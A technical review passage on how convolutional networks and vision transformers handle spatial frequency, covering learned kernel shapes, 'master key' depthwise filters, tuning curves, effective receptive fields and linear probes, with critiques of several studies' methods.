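When a ReLU is applied to a single sine wave, half of the output's energy stays at the original frequency, about 41% moves to frequency zero, and 9% moves to twice the original frequency. When the input contains several waves, the output also contains waves at the sums and differences of their frequencies. Which values the ReLU sets to zero depends on the image, so the mixing differs between images.

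The modulus also mixes frequencies, but with complex wavelets it moves energy mainly to lower ones. Bruna and Mallat note that this fails for real-valued wavelets, because the modulus then has a sharp corner wherever the response crosses zero. Ordinary networks have real-valued kernels. They could still approximate an envelope by adding the outputs of several ReLUs, but they are not constrained to do so.

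Downsampling a feature map adds a second kind of mixing through aliasing, but coarse structure may survive both kinds. Smith and colleagues studied residual blocks whose learned correction always shrinks distances. If low frequencies dominate the difference between two images, the coarse versions of those images must stay some minimum distance apart after the block. Extending this result to a whole network requires low frequencies to dominate the difference again before every later downsampling step. Smith and colleagues did not prove that they do, and doubt it can be proved without further assumptions. Even if the condition holds, the result guarantees only that coarse differences persist, and they could still mix with fine ones.

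### A bottleneck of a few frequencies

A pyramid keeps every frequency band, but Wen and Jacot (2024), in *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?*, give a reason for deep networks to discard most of them. They extend representation cost to nonlinear networks with many channels, again under weight decay, and study how the cost grows with depth.

Suppose the first few layers transform the image into some internal code, the last few turn the code into the output, and all the layers between simply pass the code along. Passing one frequency in one channel through a layer that pools its maps takes a weight of $1/\tilde m_i$, where $\tilde m_i$ is the fraction of that frequency the pooling lets through. The price per layer for the whole code is therefore

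$$\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in I_c} \frac{1}{\tilde m_i^2},$$

with $I_c$ the set of frequencies in channel $c$. In a very deep network this price outweighs everything else. The cheapest network uses a code with few frequencies, and preferably low ones, since pooling weakens high frequencies and makes them dearer to carry. Wen and Jacot call the lowest achievable price the convolution bottleneck rank. They proved that the cost per layer in the limit of great depth is no higher than this rank, and conjecture that the two are equal. They also proved that when the total of squared weights is close enough to its minimum, most layers have weights concentrated on a few frequencies.

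Their trained networks showed the pattern clearly. An 11-layer classifier of handwritten digits kept six signals, all at frequency zero, as expected when the last step averages over position. A network that predicted the path of a falling ball kept one constant and two pairs of waves at the lowest nonzero frequency. The phase of the stronger pair encoded the ball's position, and the phase difference between the pairs encoded its velocity.

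The most instructive case used images made by multiplying a random smooth shape by a fine repeating pattern. All the energy in such an image lies near the pattern's high frequency. In the middle layers, however, the shape appeared at low frequencies and the pattern at a single high frequency. The network had separated the shape from the pattern, as a scattering transform does, which required nonlinear functions. This network did separate two scales, but they were scales in the structure of the data rather than bands of the input spectrum.

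These experiments used small, simple tasks, kernels as large as the image, and images whose opposite edges join. Wen and Jacot expect small kernels to produce a similar bottleneck, though perhaps not one made of single frequencies. They have not shown that gradient descent reaches the low-norm solutions in their theorems.

### Noise and random labels as tests

The explanations predict different results for networks trained on noise, which lacks the structure of photographs, and for networks trained with random labels, which remove any connection between the images and the task.

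| Suggested cause | White noise | Noise with the spectrum of photographs | Photographs with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution itself | Oriented band-pass kernels | Oriented band-pass kernels | Oriented band-pass kernels |
| Edges and sparse structure | No such kernels | No such kernels | Such kernels, if images alone shape them |
| Energy at each frequency | No preferred frequency | Same preference as for photographs | Same preference as with true labels |
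| Stability to deformation | No separation, unless labels survive deformation | No separation, unless labels survive deformation | No separation |

Hadji and Wildes base part of their case on Ralph Linsker's 1986 simulations, in which oriented filters developed from random input under a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. Only the first layer in such simulations cleanly tests whether filters can develop from uncorrelated input, because once a layer blurs white noise, every later layer receives input with correlations between neighbouring positions.

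Torralba and Weiss obtained sinusoidal filters from fractal noise, so such filters can arise without edges in the images, at least with their pooling and loss. Chowers and Weiss found nearly the same energy profile in the first layer with random labels as with true ones, which is evidence against stability and usefulness for recognition as causes of that layer's frequency preference. The remaining candidates, convolution and the images' energy spectrum, are hard to separate using photographs because the principal components of photographs are close to waves.

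A sharper test would train an ordinary classifier to memorise random labels for images of white noise, then compare its individual first-layer kernels with those of an untrained copy. The trained kernels should be clearly more band-pass and oriented than the untrained ones if convolution itself is the cause, but no more so if the energy spectrum is the cause. The kernels have to be compared individually because a set of band-pass kernels that covers all frequencies evenly has the same flat total energy profile as a set of random kernels. The network would also have to avoid the pooling and loss used by Torralba and Weiss, who prove that sinusoids are optimal in that setup even for white noise.

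## What the learned filters look like when measured

According to the eigenfunction argument, every layer should have oriented band-pass kernels. Hadji and Wildes tested this prediction on three trained ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16 (a plain stack of 3 × 3 kernels) and ResNet50 (which has residual connections). They fitted a wave under a Gaussian window to every kernel by least squares, adjusting the wave's frequency and direction and the window's width. The error of each fit is the root-mean-square (RMS) difference between the learned and fitted weights.

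### Small errors from small weights

The median error was under 0.04 in AlexNet's first layer and under 0.02 in every later layer. For comparison, Hadji and Wildes added about 6% noise to an ideal filter and got an error of 0.04. A few kernels had errors around 0.1 or more. These were flat or had no visible structure, and Hadji and Wildes attributed them to failed learning.

These errors are in the units of the weights, and Hadji and Wildes report no rescaling. A model that predicts zero for every weight has an RMS error equal to the RMS weight, so any kernel with small weights will seem to fit well. AlexNet's standard recipe draws the starting weights of its convolutional layers from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01. The all-zero model would therefore have an error of about 0.01 on an untrained copy, well within the range that Hadji and Wildes count as a good fit. The noise test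 doesn't resolve this problem. If 6% noise produces an error of 0.04, the ideal filter must have values of order one, and the same error would be about twice the size of the weights in a kernel whose weights are around 0.02.

Weight size might also explain why the errors differ between networks. Each output of AlexNet's first layer sums 363 weighted inputs (11 × 11 pixels in three colours), compared with 147 in ResNet50 and 27 in VGG16. Layers that sum fewer inputs generally need larger weights, and the first-layer errors rose from AlexNet to ResNet50 to VGG16. Hadji and Wildes suggest kernel size as the cause, which is also possible.

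Kernel size matters for a different reason. A 3 × 3 kernel has nine numbers, and the model has three adjustable parameters, or five if the wave's amplitude and phase are free as well. How well would it fit random numbers? Make the window flat and allow only the four waves that complete whole cycles across the 3 × 3 grid, one horizontal, one vertical and two diagonal. With free amplitude and phase, each wave covers two of the nine independent directions in which a kernel can vary. If the weights are independent Gaussian noise, the best of the four waves captures on average

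$$\frac{2}{9}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14\right) \approx 0.46$$

of the kernel's energy. The full model can only do better. An 11 × 11 kernel has 60 such waves, and the same calculation gives $\frac{2}{121}(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{60}) \approx 0.08$. A good fit in AlexNet's first layer is thus real evidence of structure, but a good fit to a 3 × 3 kernel is much weaker evidence. A fair test would give the share of each kernel's energy that the model captures, next to the share for random kernels of the same size.

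A kernel can fit the model very well without being band-pass, because the model becomes a plain Gaussian blur, which is low-pass, when the wave's frequency is zero. Hadji and Wildes report the errors but not the fitted frequencies, so their results do not show how many kernels are band-pass.

### Patterns shared across many kernels

*Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (2020) finds that in VGG-19, Inception v2 and ResNet-50, the kernels that feed one output channel tend to be scaled copies of a shared "blueprint", though nothing in the design of an ordinary convolutional layer makes them alike. It measures their similarity by how much of their variance a single principal component explains.

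This similarity makes ordinary layers easier to interpret. If every kernel feeding output $c$ is a multiple $a_{c,c'}$ of one blueprint $b_c$, then

$$\sum_{c'} a_{c,c'}\,(b_c \star x_{c'}) = b_c \star \sum_{c'} a_{c,c'}\, x_{c'} .$$

The layer in effect mixes its input channels into one map and then filters that map with $b_c$. The kernels can no longer cancel one another at some frequencies and not at others, so the frequency response of $b_c$ describes the whole operation. Real layers follow this pattern only approximately.

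Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, looked for patterns common to a whole layer. They trained VGG-11, which has eight convolutional layers, on ImageNet with kernels widened to 7 × 7 to make their shapes easier to see. For each layer, they computed the covariance between the 49 kernel positions, averaged over all pairs of input and output channels. The eigenvectors of this covariance are the principal components of the layer's kernels, and each eigenvalue gives the amount of variation along its component.

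The first layer had different eigenvectors from the rest, but from the second layer on, the leading eigenvectors were almost the same at every depth, though slightly wider in deeper layers. These later layers differed mainly in their eigenvalues. Their leading eigenvectors also looked the same whether Guth and Ménard used 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 kernels, and whether they trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or a shrunken ImageNet.

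How surprising is this agreement? Consider kernels of three weights, each with variance 1, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between the two ends. Their covariance has these eigenvectors:

| Eigenvector | Type | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.54, 0.64, 0.54) | low-pass | 61% |
| (0.71, 0, −0.71) | band-pass | 25% |
| (0.45, −0.77, 0.45) | roughly high-pass | 14% |

If the population of kernels looks the same when mirrored, the band-pass pattern will be there whatever the correlations, because it is the only three-weight pattern that mirroring turns into its negative. Photographs look much the same when mirrored, so populations of kernels trained on them probably do too. Much of the agreement between networks could therefore come from smoothness and symmetry alone. Guth and Ménard mention earlier proposals that symmetries of the data determine some features of the weights.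 Training still has to produce the smoothness, since independent random weights vary equally in all directions and so have no preferred patterns.

Eigenvectors also describe how a population of kernels varies, rather than what individual kernels look like. For example, if half the kernels are (1, 0, 0) and half are (0, 0, 1), none of them favours any frequency. But after their average is subtracted, they vary only along (1, 0, −1), which is band-pass.

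Guth and Ménard then trained networks on ImageNet with random labels and found the same eigenvectors, slightly distorted. The shapes of the kernels therefore depend little on learning to recognise objects. This extends Chowers and Weiss's finding about energy profiles beyond the first layer. The labels have a far larger effect on the weights that mix channels. Guth and Ménard compared these weights in networks with fixed spatial filters, using a scale where 0 is the similarity expected by chance and 1 is the highest similarity that the sample of weights allows. Networks trained on true labels scored only about 0.2 when compared with networks trained on random labels, whereas networks trained on two different sets of random labels were very similar up to the fifth layer.

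### A survey of 1.4 billion kernels

A much larger sample comes from *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022), which collected every 3 × 3 kernel from 647 trained networks, about 1.46 billion in all. The networks covered 11 tasks and 71 datasets, though 355 of the 647 were ImageNet classifiers. Gavrikov and Keuper divided each kernel by its largest absolute weight, so that only its shape counted, and expressed it as an average kernel plus a weighted sum of nine principal components. They then compared the distributions of the nine component weights between groups of networks.

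The principal components looked alike in most groups, but their order and shares of the variance changed. The distributions differed little between tasks, image types or networks of the same family. They differed most in the first and last layers. The discriminators of generative adversarial networks, which learn to tell real images from generated ones, were a clear exception, with kernels that were close to random.

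The survey also has the baseline that Hadji and Wildes lack. Let $\hat a_i$ be the share of a layer's variance along component $i$. Gavrikov and Keuper computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{9} \hat a_i \log_{10} \hat a_i ,$$

and did the same for layers of random kernels. A large random layer comes close to the maximum, $\log_{10} 9 \approx 0.95$, because its variance is spread evenly over all nine components. Trained layers averaged 0.69, falling from 0.75 early in the network to 0.5 at the end. Raising 10 to the power $H$ converts these figures to an effective number of components, about nine for random kernels and five for trained ones, with a fall from 5.6 to 3.2 over depth.

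Training gives kernels some structure, but low entropy can also be a sign of wasted capacity. When Gavrikov and Keuper trained networks that were far too large for small, simple datasets, the entropy of the deep layers fell almost to zero because the kernels became scaled copies of each other. Across the whole collection, an average of 12% of the kernels in a layer had only near-zero weights, and in about one layer in ten, more than half did. Entropy also doesn't depend on which patterns carry the variance, so a layer of identical blurs would score as low as a layer of identical band-pass filters.

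### Depthwise kernels, and the claim that they are universal

Depthwise kernels are easier to interpret one at a time. Most studies of them use ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks with 7 × 7 depthwise kernels. In each ConvNeXt block, only the depthwise step combines information from different positions.

In 2024 Zahra Babaiee and colleagues used an unsupervised method to cluster the depthwise kernels of trained networks, and the clusters resembled Gaussians, differences of Gaussians and their derivatives. *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025) recounts that these clusters included over 90% of the kernels in ConvNeXt and over 95% in ConvNeXt V2. These percentages are high, but the family of filters is broad, including both low-pass blurs and band-pass derivatives, at any width and with any amount of noise.

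The group then asked whether deep kernels are specific to their task. In 2014, Jason Yosinski and colleagues had copied layers from a network trained on one half of ImageNet into a network for the other half. Performance got worse as they copied deeper layers, and many researchers concluded that deep filters are specialised. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with ConvNeXt Tiny, but copied only the depthwise kernels. They took these kernels from a network trained on man-made objects, froze them, and trained the remaining weights on natural objects.

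The network with copied kernels reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as one with its own kernels. Shuffling the copied kernels between layers lowered accuracy only to 86.2%, and using the kernels of the first three layers throughout the network did not reduce accuracy. On other datasets, kernels from a larger dataset usually did better than kernels from a smaller one, even when the subjects had little in common, such as food and pets. Based on these results, Babaiee and colleagues propose that depthwise kernels converge on "master key" sets that suit any visual data.

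The experiments show that the kernels are interchangeable, but not necessarily universal. Kernels might transfer well because they have all converged on the right shapes, or because the exact shapes matter little once the channel mixing can adapt. Guth and Ménard cite work in which networks with spatial filters frozen at random values did about as well as ordinary ones. But the advantage of larger source datasets suggests that some kernels are better than others. To separate the two explanations, the transfer experiments would need two controls, one with frozen random kernels and one with frozen kernels that are random but smooth.

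### From thousands of kernels to eight

In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters*, Babaiee and colleagues make the stronger claim that depthwise kernels are mostly scaled and shifted copies of eight patterns, which they found in several steps.

1. They collected the 7 × 7 kernels of many trained networks, subtracted each kernel's mean and scaled it to unit length.
2. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to represent each kernel by a single number between 0 and 1.
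3. They took 50 evenly spaced numbers from that range and decoded each into a candidate kernel.
4. They replaced each of the 6,624 depthwise kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with its closest match of the form $af' + b$, where $f'$ is a candidate, $a$ rescales it and $b$ adds the same constant to all 49 weights.
5. They removed candidates one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss hurt accuracy least. Accuracy held up until about ten remained.
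6. They sampled four new candidates around each of the ten best and repeated the removal, which left eight.

The same search on a smaller ConvNeXt found a similar set of kernels. As a control, Babaiee and colleagues substituted eight random kernels, and accuracy fell to chance. This is a weak control because a random pattern of 49 numbers resembles hardly any smooth kernel. Eight smooth patterns unrelated to Gaussians would have been a harder test.

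The procedure also limits what the search could find. The autoencoder describes each candidate by a single number, so all the candidates lie on one curve through the space of kernels. And the search kept the patterns that the network needed most, which are not necessarily the most typical. Replacing ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's kernels with their nearest matches among the eight patterns lowers its accuracy by several points before any retraining, so many of the kernels must differ from those matches in ways that affect accuracy.

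### The eight filters as scale-space filters

Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, compared the eight with discrete versions of the Gaussian blur and its derivatives. They began by measuring where each filter's weight lies. Treat the absolute value $|h(p)|$ at position $p$ as a mass. The average position and the spread are then

$$M = \frac{\sum_p p\,|h(p)|}{\sum_p |h(p)|}, \qquad V = \frac{\sum_p p\,p^{T}\,|h(p)|}{\sum_p |h(p)|} - M M^{T}.$$

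$V$ is a 2 × 2 matrix with the horizontal and vertical variances on its diagonal. For the horizontal derivative of a Gaussian, $|h|$ is proportional to $|x|\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,e^{-y^2/2\sigma^2}$. The vertical variance is $\sigma^2$, and the horizontal variance is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty x^3 e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx}{\int_0^\infty x\, e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx} = \frac{2\sigma^4}{\sigma^2} = 2\sigma^2 .$$

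A Gaussian derivative should therefore have twice as much variance along its own direction as across it. Filter 5 has variances of 3.85 and 1.85, a ratio of 2.08, and Filter 6, its vertical counterpart, has a ratio of 2.05.

The close match in these ratios is partly luck. The calculation assumes a continuous image, but on a 7 × 7 grid the ideal discrete derivative with $\sigma = 1$ has a ratio of about 2.5. The learned filters also have heavier edges than the model. Across the middle row of Filter 5, the weights are 0.20, 0.20, 0.54, −0.03, −0.53, −0.20 and −0.22, whereas a Gaussian derivative of similar height would have fallen to about 0.06 three pixels from the centre. $V$ multiplies each weight by its squared distance, so these edge weights inflate it. Lindeberg and colleagues recognised the problem and estimated the scales from a second version of $V$ that gives the edges less influence.

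Filters 1 to 4 are finer, with average positions 0.56 to 0.69 pixels from the centre, each in a different direction (up, down, left or right). The simplest explanation is that they take the difference between two adjacent pixels, which would put the average position half a pixel off centre. Filter 7 sharpens the image by adding to each pixel a multiple of its difference from its surroundings, and Filter 8 is a slight Gaussian blur.

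All eight filters line up with the image axes. A Gaussian derivative at 45° would have off-diagonal entries in $V$ a third as large as the diagonal ones, but in Filters 5 and 6 the off-diagonal entries are at most 5% as large. Lindeberg and colleagues point out that combining horizontal and vertical derivatives can give a derivative in any direction, which is the principle behind the steerable pyramid. This could hold only loosely in ConvNeXt, because each kernel acts on a different map. The alignment may also be partly a result of the search, which was limited to eight filters. Several of the typical AlexNet kernels that Hadji and Wildes show are diagonal.

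The fitted scales appear to form two groups. With the fitting method that best preserved the network's accuracy, $\sigma$ averages about 0.96 pixels for Filters 5 and 6 and 0.63 for Filters 1 to 4 and 8. The ratio is about 1.5, or 0.6 of an octave, whereas neighbouring levels of a pyramid are a full octave apart. The gap mostly closed when Lindeberg and colleagues kept the filter shapes but let training adjust each kernel's $\sigma$, with averages of roughly 0.65 for Filters 5 and 6 and 0.53 for Filters 1 to 4. They also changed how they put the Gaussian on the grid, which may account for some of the shift. The blurs cover a wide range, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so any range of scales in these kernels is in the blurs rather than in two groups of derivatives.

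### How many of the eight are band-pass?

The fitted models can be used to test the kernel claim by checking for a peak between zero and the highest frequency. The discrete Gaussian blur multiplies the amplitude of a wave of $\omega$ radians per pixel by $e^{\sigma^2(\cos\omega - 1)}$. Taking the difference between adjacent pixels then multiplies it by $2\sin(\omega/2)$, while the centred difference used in Filters 5 and 6 multiplies it by $\sin\omega$ instead. The table applies these formulas to the fitted scales and lists how many of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's 6,624 kernels Lindeberg and colleagues matched to each type.

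| Filters | Model | Frequencies passed | Kernels matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Difference of adjacent pixels | Mostly high: the response at the highest frequency is 80–97% of the peak | 674 (10%) |
| 5–6 | Gaussian derivative | Band-pass, with a peak at waves of 6 to 8 pixels | 859 (13%) |
| 7 | Sharpening | All, with high frequencies strengthened | 915 (14%) |
| 8 | Gaussian blur | Low: the response at the highest horizontal or vertical frequency is about half the maximum | 4,176 (63%) |

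Only two of the eight filters are clearly band-pass, and they account for about one kernel in eight. Filters 1 to 4 technically pass the test, but they are nearly high-pass.

The 63% matched to the blur are harder to classify, because the matching allows any constant $b$. As extracted, Filter 8 has 0.92 at its centre, about 0.15 at the four nearest positions and roughly −0.04 almost everywhere else. The extraction subtracts each kernel's mean, so these weights sum to zero and the filter gives no response to uniform areas, which means it is not low-pass. Adding 0.04 to every weight turns it into an ordinary blur. A constant added to all 49 weights adds a multiple of the local average to the output, and this is what separates a low-pass filter from a band-pass one. Lindeberg and colleagues regard the constant as inessential, which may be true for describing shape. Some of the 4,176 kernels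 could therefore be band-pass, with a bright centre and a broad dark surround. Finding out would require computing frequency responses from the original kernels, with their means left in, and comparing them with those of an untrained copy.

### The maps that deep kernels filter

Even if every deep kernel turned out to be band-pass, it would be band-pass on the map it receives, which in a deep layer is not the image. ConvNeXt shrinks its maps in four stages, to 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the image's width. If each map were a blurred, shrunken copy of a 224-pixel image, Filter 5 would respond most strongly to about 7.4, 3.7, 1.9 and 0.9 cycles per image in the four stages. These frequencies are an octave apart, so similar kernels at every depth would then be what a pyramid requires, since Burt and Adelson also applied the same weights to successively coarser grids.

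But the maps result from many nonlinear steps. In the picture of two pieces of wood that Adelson and colleagues described, a channel might record the strength of fine vertical grain at each position. Filter 5 would then respond to the join between the pieces. Its output would vary slowly across the image but depend on detail a few pixels wide, so neither the kernel's shape nor its position in the network would reveal which image frequencies the filter uses.

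Signals that depthwise kernels separate may also be mixed again within the same block. ConvNeXt's next channel-mixing layer combines all the channels at each position, 96 in the first stage, so a single output channel can contain both blurred signals and derivatives. The block then adds its result to its unfiltered input. Finding band-pass kernels in every layer would therefore establish the kernel claim but leave the activation and dependence claims open.

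## Reading scale and frequency from a network's activations

The most direct test of the activation claim uses gratings, which are images with a single spatial frequency. Plotting a channel's response against the grating's frequency gives a tuning curve.

### Tuning curves

*Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* describes a typical procedure that uses 1,500 images of gratings, at 25 frequencies from 4.48 to 112 cycles per image, with 15 orientations and 4 phases for each frequency. The procedure averages each channel's response over orientation, phase and position, and takes the frequency with the highest average as the channel's preferred frequency.

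Its frequencies are equally spaced, so only two fall in the lowest octave and 13 in the highest. A channel that prefers 2 cycles per image will appear to prefer 4.48. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* uses half-octave steps from 2.5 to 56 cycles per image, which suit questions about pyramids better. The averaging can also affect the measured preference. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) first finds each unit's best orientation and measures frequency tuning only there, which can give a different answer if the preferred frequency changes with orientation.

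A tuning curve also differs from the kernel's frequency response, because a ReLU and a learned constant come in between. Suppose a grating makes the kernel's output a wave of amplitude $A$, and the learned constant subtracts $T$ before the ReLU. For $A > T$, the average response over all phases is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left(\sqrt{A^2 - T^2} - T \arccos\frac{T}{A}\right).$$

With a threshold of $T = 0.5$, a kernel that passes one frequency at amplitude 1 and another at 0.6 produces average activations of 0.109 and 0.012, a ratio of about 9 to 1. Doubling the contrast of both gratings reduces the ratio to 2.5 to 1. Narrow tuning may therefore come from the threshold and the contrast rather than the kernel. A tuning curve measured at only one contrast, as in *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018), cannot separate these effects from the kernel's own tuning.

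### The early layers of InceptionV1

Gratings test only for properties the experimenter already has in mind. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to describe all 1,056 units in the first five layers of one ImageNet classifier. For each unit, they generated an image that activates it as strongly as possible, found the photographs it responds to most, and examined its weights. They grouped the units into families, which they describe as partly categories of convenience, and spent only a few minutes on many of the units.

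Most first-layer units are Gabor-like filters or colour-contrast detectors. The Gabor filters usually come in pairs, each the negative of the other, and the second layer adds their rectified outputs. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$, the sum is the modulus of the filter's response, an operation that Bruna and Mallat built into the scattering transform by hand. These second-layer units respond to an edge whichever side is dark, and they still respond when the edge shifts slightly. By the third layer, some units respond to fine textures and others to coarse ones.

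The same feature also appears at several sizes, usually in different layers. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020) shows one pattern of weights combining small curves into small circles, and a similar pattern deeper in the network combining large curves into large circles. This resembles an image pyramid, but a shape's size is not the same as its spatial frequency. A large circle drawn with a thin line contains fine detail that a detector for large circles could rely on.

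Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) describe the clearest case of frequency-specific channels in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. They found 15 units in the fourth layer that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or smooth structure on the other, such as a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. When tested on synthetic images whose two halves had different frequencies, each unit responded over a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

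Schubert and colleagues then factorised the weights feeding these detectors, and two groups of earlier units emerged. One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low, with little regard to orientation. If $h$ and $l$ are the local strengths of the two groups on the left and right, a detector computes roughly

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(h_{\text{left}} - h_{\text{right}} + l_{\text{right}} - l_{\text{left}}\big).$$

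A grating that fills the image has the same frequency on both sides of a high-low frequency detector's receptive field, so the response is zero. An ordinary tuning curve would therefore miss these units, even though they compare frequencies. Boundary detectors in the next layer add the outputs of high-low detectors of opposite polarity. The sum is again a modulus, so the boundary detectors respond to a change of texture in either direction. Detecting the join between Adelson and colleagues' two pieces of wood requires much the same sequence of filtering, rectifying and comparing.

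Such a detector could not work if the previous layer had lost the distinction between coarse and fine patterns. This supports the activation claim, but for two broad groups of units rather than a series of octaves. The network also routes these connections through a bottleneck of a few intermediate channels, which might itself produce a tidy split. However, Schubert and colleagues found similar splits in other networks without that bottleneck. They also found detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, about 30% of the way through each network. Their evidence that later layers use the detectors is the size of the connecting weights, not the effect of removing the detectors.

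Mouse visual cortex may contain something similar. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used images with one grating filling the object and a different one filling the background. Models of 99% of the neurons preferred images with a boundary between the two gratings, while most simulated simple cells preferred a single grating.

### How much of its receptive field a unit uses

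A unit's nominal receptive field depends only on kernel widths $k_i$ and strides $s_j$:

$$1 + \sum_{i} (k_i - 1)\prod_{j<i} s_j .$$

The pixels in a unit's receptive field do not all influence its output equally. Three layers of three-wide kernels with a stride of 1 cover seven pixels, which have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the output, respectively. If all the weights are equal, the central pixel has seven times the influence of the pixel at either end.

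Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured influence by the gradient of the unit's output with respect to each pixel. For $n$ layers with equal weights, the influence approaches a Gaussian with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}} .$$

With 20 layers of three-wide kernels, the nominal field is 41 pixels wide, but the effective field, measured as four standard deviations, is only 15. With 100 layers, the widths are 201 and 33. The effective field grows with the square root of depth, while the nominal field grows linearly. Luo and colleagues found nearly the same growth in networks with random weights, and a roughly Gaussian shape even with ReLUs, so the shape comes largely from the architecture. Training widens the field. In a network for labelling street scenes, units with a nominal field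 of 505 pixels had an effective diameter of about 100 before training and almost 150 after it.

Newer designs with larger kernels have wider effective receptive fields. In *UniConvNet*, Wang and Xi (2025) show that ResNet-101 has a small, Gaussian-like field, while two networks with very large kernels have much wider, less Gaussian ones. But larger kernels do not remove the gap between nominal and effective size. *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (2026) reports that in U-Nets trained to find blood vessels, the fraction of the nominal field in use falls as kernels grow.

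A unit's effective receptive field limits how long a wave it can identify. A unit that draws on 150 pixels can hardly distinguish a wave 1,000 pixels long from a slight slope in brightness. The effective receptive field does not show which frequencies the unit responds to most strongly. For example, a given pixel has the same amount of influence in the kernels (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (−1/2, 0, 1/2), but the first passes constant and alternating rows in full and the second blocks both.

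### Linear probes

Examining units one by one can miss information that is spread over many of them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) rewrote the network's activations as sums of directions from a learned dictionary and found curve detectors that the unit-by-unit survey had missed. A unit-by-unit search for frequency bands could miss some of them in the same way.

A linear probe searches all directions at once for one chosen property. Let $z(x)$ be the frozen activations for image $x$, and $E(x)$ the property. Ridge regression finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

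$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big(E(x) - w\cdot z(x) - b\big)^2 + \lambda |w|^2$$

over $n$ training images. The score is how well $w \cdot z + b$ predicts $E$ on new images. The penalty $\lambda$ discourages the probe from fitting noise, but it also makes the score depend on the size of the activations. Like weight decay in a one-layer network, it shrinks the fitted weights most along directions in which the activations vary little. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by ten could therefore raise its score without adding any information.

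The choice of target matters as much. Kitessa and Zhao, in *Beyond Compression*, use the share of an image's energy in each of 12 frequency bands, each about 0.6 of an octave wide for a 224-pixel image. The shares sum to one, so they cannot vary independently. If an image's power falls as $1/f^s$, three successive octaves hold equal shares when $s = 2$, and 57%, 29% and 14% of their combined energy when $s = 3$. A layer that recorded only $s$ would help predict all three. Good scores in every band may therefore mean that the layer registers how sharp or blurred the image is, not that it holds 12 separate signals.

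### Spectral accessibility in three vision transformers

Kitessa and Zhao applied their probe to 10,000 images from ImageNet and 10,000 from COCO, another photograph collection, using 80% for fitting and 20% for testing. They probed two versions of CLIP, which learned to match images with text, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. All three are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and combine information across tokens through averages whose weights depend on the tokens' content. Only the first stage, which produces the tokens, is a convolution.

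Accessibility is the correlation between predicted and true energy shares. On ImageNet, its average over the 12 bands was as follows.

| Stage | CLIP, 14-pixel patches | CLIP, 32-pixel patches | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the convolution | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Intermediate layer | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Last layer | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Output | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The intermediate layer scored highest in every model and on both datasets, but only one intermediate layer was tested per model, so the location of the peak is uncertain.

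CLIP's output comes from a learned projection that shortens the last layer's vector, from 1,024 numbers to 768 in the larger model. Shortening alone would probably lose some frequency information, so Kitessa and Zhao compared the learned projection with 20 random projections to the same length. The learned projection lost about as much as the random ones, so it does not seem to select for frequency.

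In the equivalent baseline for DINOv2, Kitessa and Zhao replaced the random projection with a random rotation, because DINOv2's output has the same number of dimensions as its last layer. Rotating the activations doesn't change the predictions of ridge regression, since the weights can rotate with them at the same penalty, so the baseline loss is always exactly zero. DINOv2's drop from 0.60 to 0.51 compares the average of the patch tokens with a separate summary token from the same layer, so it isn't a before-and-after comparison either.

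### Why the first stage scores so low

Kitessa and Zhao attribute the weak first stage to its small receptive field, since one patch cannot capture relations between distant regions, but the probe's averaging offers a simpler explanation. They average the first stage's tokens over all patches, and this stage is linear, so this is equivalent to applying the kernels to an average patch. A 224-pixel image is 16 patches wide when each patch is 14 pixels. Averaging these patches cancels every wave except those with a whole number of cycles per patch, which are at multiples of 16 cycles per image. With 32-pixel patches, only multiples of 7 remain.

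A linear output does not measure the energy of even the surviving waves. A wave of amplitude $a$ and phase $\varphi$ contributes roughly $a\cos\varphi$ to the output, while its energy is proportional to $a^2$. If all phases are equally likely, this contribution and the energy are uncorrelated. The same would be true for a patch the size of the whole image, so a low score here is not evidence about receptive fields.

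Average brightness, which survives the averaging of patches, may explain why the scores are not close to zero. Before computing each spectrum, Kitessa and Zhao multiply the image by a Hann window, which fades it out towards the edges. They describe removing the zero-frequency component afterwards, but not subtracting the average brightness beforehand. The window turns a uniform image of brightness $m$ into a constant plus waves of one cycle per image, which put energy of $5m^2/64$ into the lowest band and none into the others. Real variation with variance $s^2$ contributes about $9s^2/64$ over the whole spectrum. For a photograph with $m = 0.45$ and $s = 0.25$, on a scale from 0 to 1, average brightness would supply 1.8 times as much energy as all the real variation.

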